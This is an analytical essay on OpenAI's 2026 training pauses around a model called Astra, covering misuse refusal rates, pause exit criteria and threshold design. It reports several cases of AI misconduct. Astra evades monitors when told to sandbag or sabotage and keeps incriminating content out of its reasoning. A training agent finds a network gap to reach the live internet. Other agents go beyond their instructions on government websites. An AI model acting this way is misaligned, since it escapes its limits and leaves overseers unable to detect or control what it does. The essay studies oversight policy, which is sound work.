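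Astra isn't necessarily safer than Sol just because it refuses more often. Astra accepted 8.5% of forbidden requests, while Sol accepted 41%, about 4.8 times as many. If a successful request to Astra can do more than 4.8 times as much damage, the expected damage per request is higher, which is quite possible for the first model in a higher category of danger. Attackers can also try again, and eight independent attempts at 8.5% each would give them about an even chance of getting at least one answer. However, refusal is only the first layer of protection. OpenAI also uses classifiers, which block many requests that the model would accept, and investigates suspicious accounts afterwards. To judge whether Astra was safe enough, an outsider would need to know how often an attack gets through all the layers and how much harm it could then do.

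The second danger was that Astra might do harm unprompted. In the bait test that OpenAI had modelled on the break-in, Sol went for the bait in 56% of runs and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal to let it do something.

These are good results, and the difference from Sol is far too large to be luck. How much they prove about rare behaviour depends on the number of runs. By the rule of three, after 100 clean runs the behaviour could still occur in 3% of runs, which is a lot for a model that millions of people use. The tests also resemble a recent accident, and a developer is likely to train hard against anything similar after an accident.

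A broader test, which is probably the better guide to ordinary use, gave a less dramatic result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work, and its monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. This is a real improvement, but the behaviour was far from eliminated.

OpenAI's release report shows that monitoring, one of the safeguards that justified the release, worked less well on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI disclosed that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to write down anything incriminating. The monitors didn't notice when testers told it to perform badly on purpose, and it sometimes evaded them when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. The model was following instructions in these tests, and OpenAI found it less likely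 than Sol to break restrictions overall. But some of that apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitors missed, and a count of flags can't show how much.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public models in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and it may well be right. But those safeguards were off at the time, so the failure was in deciding where to use them, and improving them would not have helped.

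### The second pause

OpenAI paused again within weeks of the release. An agent in a training run was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but on September 20 it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's account. In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

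The first assumption was wrong, but the second held. The monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it 3 minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Under a stricter rule that OpenAI had announced in August for its most urgent alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the rule applied to this alert, they missed the limit by about two hours.

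On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that it was also reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and hours later it announced a wider pause (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The agencies found no sign that the agents had obtained non-public information. But the incidents happened before Astra's release and became public only after it, so nobody outside the company could weigh them when OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient.

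The wider pause covered training, evaluation and any tool use by the most capable models, but not releases. Le Recul, a small French site, reports in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) that OpenAI released another model rated Critical four days into the pause. If so, that model had presumably finished its training, and a fault in the training environment would not necessarily have made it dangerous to customers. But when a company announces that it has "paused", people can easily misunderstand what has stopped.

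This time OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and having people attack the system to look for other gaps. The pause ended on October 1, after engineers had added blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI told the public on October 23 that it had resumed training its most advanced models, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

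The first condition, closing the gap, was good because an engineer can check whether it has been met. The second, more testing, was vaguer. OpenAI had also attacked its own research systems during the July pause, and it had designed the new controls so that compromising one part would not let a model out. An agent still got out about three weeks after the largest run restarted. More testing is therefore a weak condition unless the developer also decides who will do it, for how long, and what result would keep the system paused.

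By November OpenAI had built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. The control would have saved little time in September, because nearly all the delay came before anyone gave the order.

### Is OpenAI's exit condition circular?

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Critics object that this is circular, because nobody outside the company had seen a description of that standard before OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards had met it. OpenAI could therefore follow its procedure perfectly without outsiders knowing how much risk it had accepted.

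The other wording in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* doesn't settle the matter. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, during development as well as at release. A commentary from the time of its release in 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approved of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

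Other developers' policies are no clearer. They set capability levels that would force the developer to act, but critics could find no comparable figures for when it may resume. The main exception is the security of a model's weights, for which the research organisation RAND has defined five levels. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to these levels in their policies, so an auditor could at least check whether either company had reached the level it promised.

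The timing of OpenAI's announcements makes the objection stronger. Twenty-five days after first saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI confirmed the rating and cleared the model for release in the same post. So OpenAI was never waiting for adequate safeguards on a model it had publicly rated Critical. It did delay real work during the pause, at what it called great cost, and it estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. But it treated "can't rule out" as a reason to slow down and strengthen security while some of Astra's training continued, and the halt in the framework never visibly took effect.

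OpenAI says it wanted its standards for monitoring, alignment and security to stay ahead of the models, and it paused so they could catch up. It also wanted defenders to have a capable model before attackers did. It admits that the old framework no longer covers enough, particularly the danger from models still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI expects it to be hard to make these as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

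This last point is the best defence of an unpublished standard. A company that had fixed its criteria in 2025 might have required a certain refusal rate and not mentioned agents in sealed training environments. It would then have met its own standard and still had the accident. The FDA also published no numerical standard for natalizumab's return, and instead made a judgement after reviewing the cases and hearing from a committee.

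But in that case the manufacturer did not make the decision, whereas OpenAI's own leaders decided on Astra, overseen by a board committee. A company that judges itself has more reason to write down its criteria first, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it chose them to fit the results. It could publish minimum criteria and remain free to add to them. That would let it respond to surprises and would prevent it only from quietly lowering the minimum.

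It also isn't clear who inside OpenAI now has an overall view. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, found that both accounts agree that senior staff in separate teams are responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. That arrangement may work well for a single subject, but Astra's release involved misuse, misalignment and the security of the research systems at once.

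Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. By early December it had apparently not published the new version. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI said that every model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that it will pause training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. Reviewing the model and the safeguards together is an improvement, but the company still decides what level of evidence to require.

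### Setting the bar higher for the return

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more formal approach in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails its developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, the developer would pause certain work on it and tell other developers, who would pause related work. The developers would then study the capability and put precautions in place. They would resume only when the model reached a set safety threshold. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or law. Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a serious obstacle to the versions that rely on agreement between companies.

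The threshold for resuming is stricter than the one for pausing. Similarly, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, because with a single threshold of 20 degrees, tiny changes in temperature would make it switch constantly.

The same thing can happen with a model, because every test has some error. Suppose a company pauses a model when its measured rate of serious incidents is above 10 per million tasks. The true rate is exactly 10, and the error in each test has a standard deviation of 1. If 10 is also the threshold for resuming, each weekly test is equally likely to fall on either side. Over ten weeks, the company will switch the model on or off between four and five times on average, even though the model hasn't changed.

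Now suppose the company may resume only when a test gives a rate below 8. If the model's true rate is still 10, the test would have to underestimate it by more than two standard deviations, which happens in about 2.3% of tests. The company will probably pause the model once and leave it paused until somebody improves it.

A gap is less useful if the developer can keep retesting. If each test has a 2.3% chance of giving a result below 8, there is about a 37% chance that at least one of 20 tests will do so, and a developer can easily run 20 automated tests in an afternoon. The rule should use the average of all tests since the last repair. If the errors are independent, averaging 20 tests reduces the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.22, so an average of 8 would be nearly nine standard deviations from the true score.

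One objection to a gap between the thresholds for pausing and resuming is that it treats identical models differently. A model with a true rate of 9 may stay in use if it has never been paused, while a company that has paused an equally safe model can't bring it back without improving it or getting a lucky test result. This seems unfair only if the tests are the only evidence. A company often pauses because something happened that its tests had not predicted, which is a reason to trust the same tests less the second time. That reason doesn't apply if investigators find that the pause was a false alarm caused by a wrong result, so the company should then be able to resume at once, without meeting the stricter threshold.

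A pause can also last too long. During the 16 months without natalizumab, patients with multiple sclerosis went without a drug that reduced their relapses, and the extra time didn't reveal that people taking it on its own could get PML. For a hosted AI model, a developer can reduce this kind of harm by bringing back the safest uses first. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it prioritized safety and alignment research in moving work to its more secure systems.

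Alaga and Schuett's scheme puts one threshold above the other but doesn't specify what precautions would be adequate for a model that can, for example, find unknown flaws in well-defended software. It also can't prevent every repeated pause. OpenAI's second pause followed a new failure in the network controls, not a noisy measurement of an old one, and the company has said it expects to pause again as other problems emerge.
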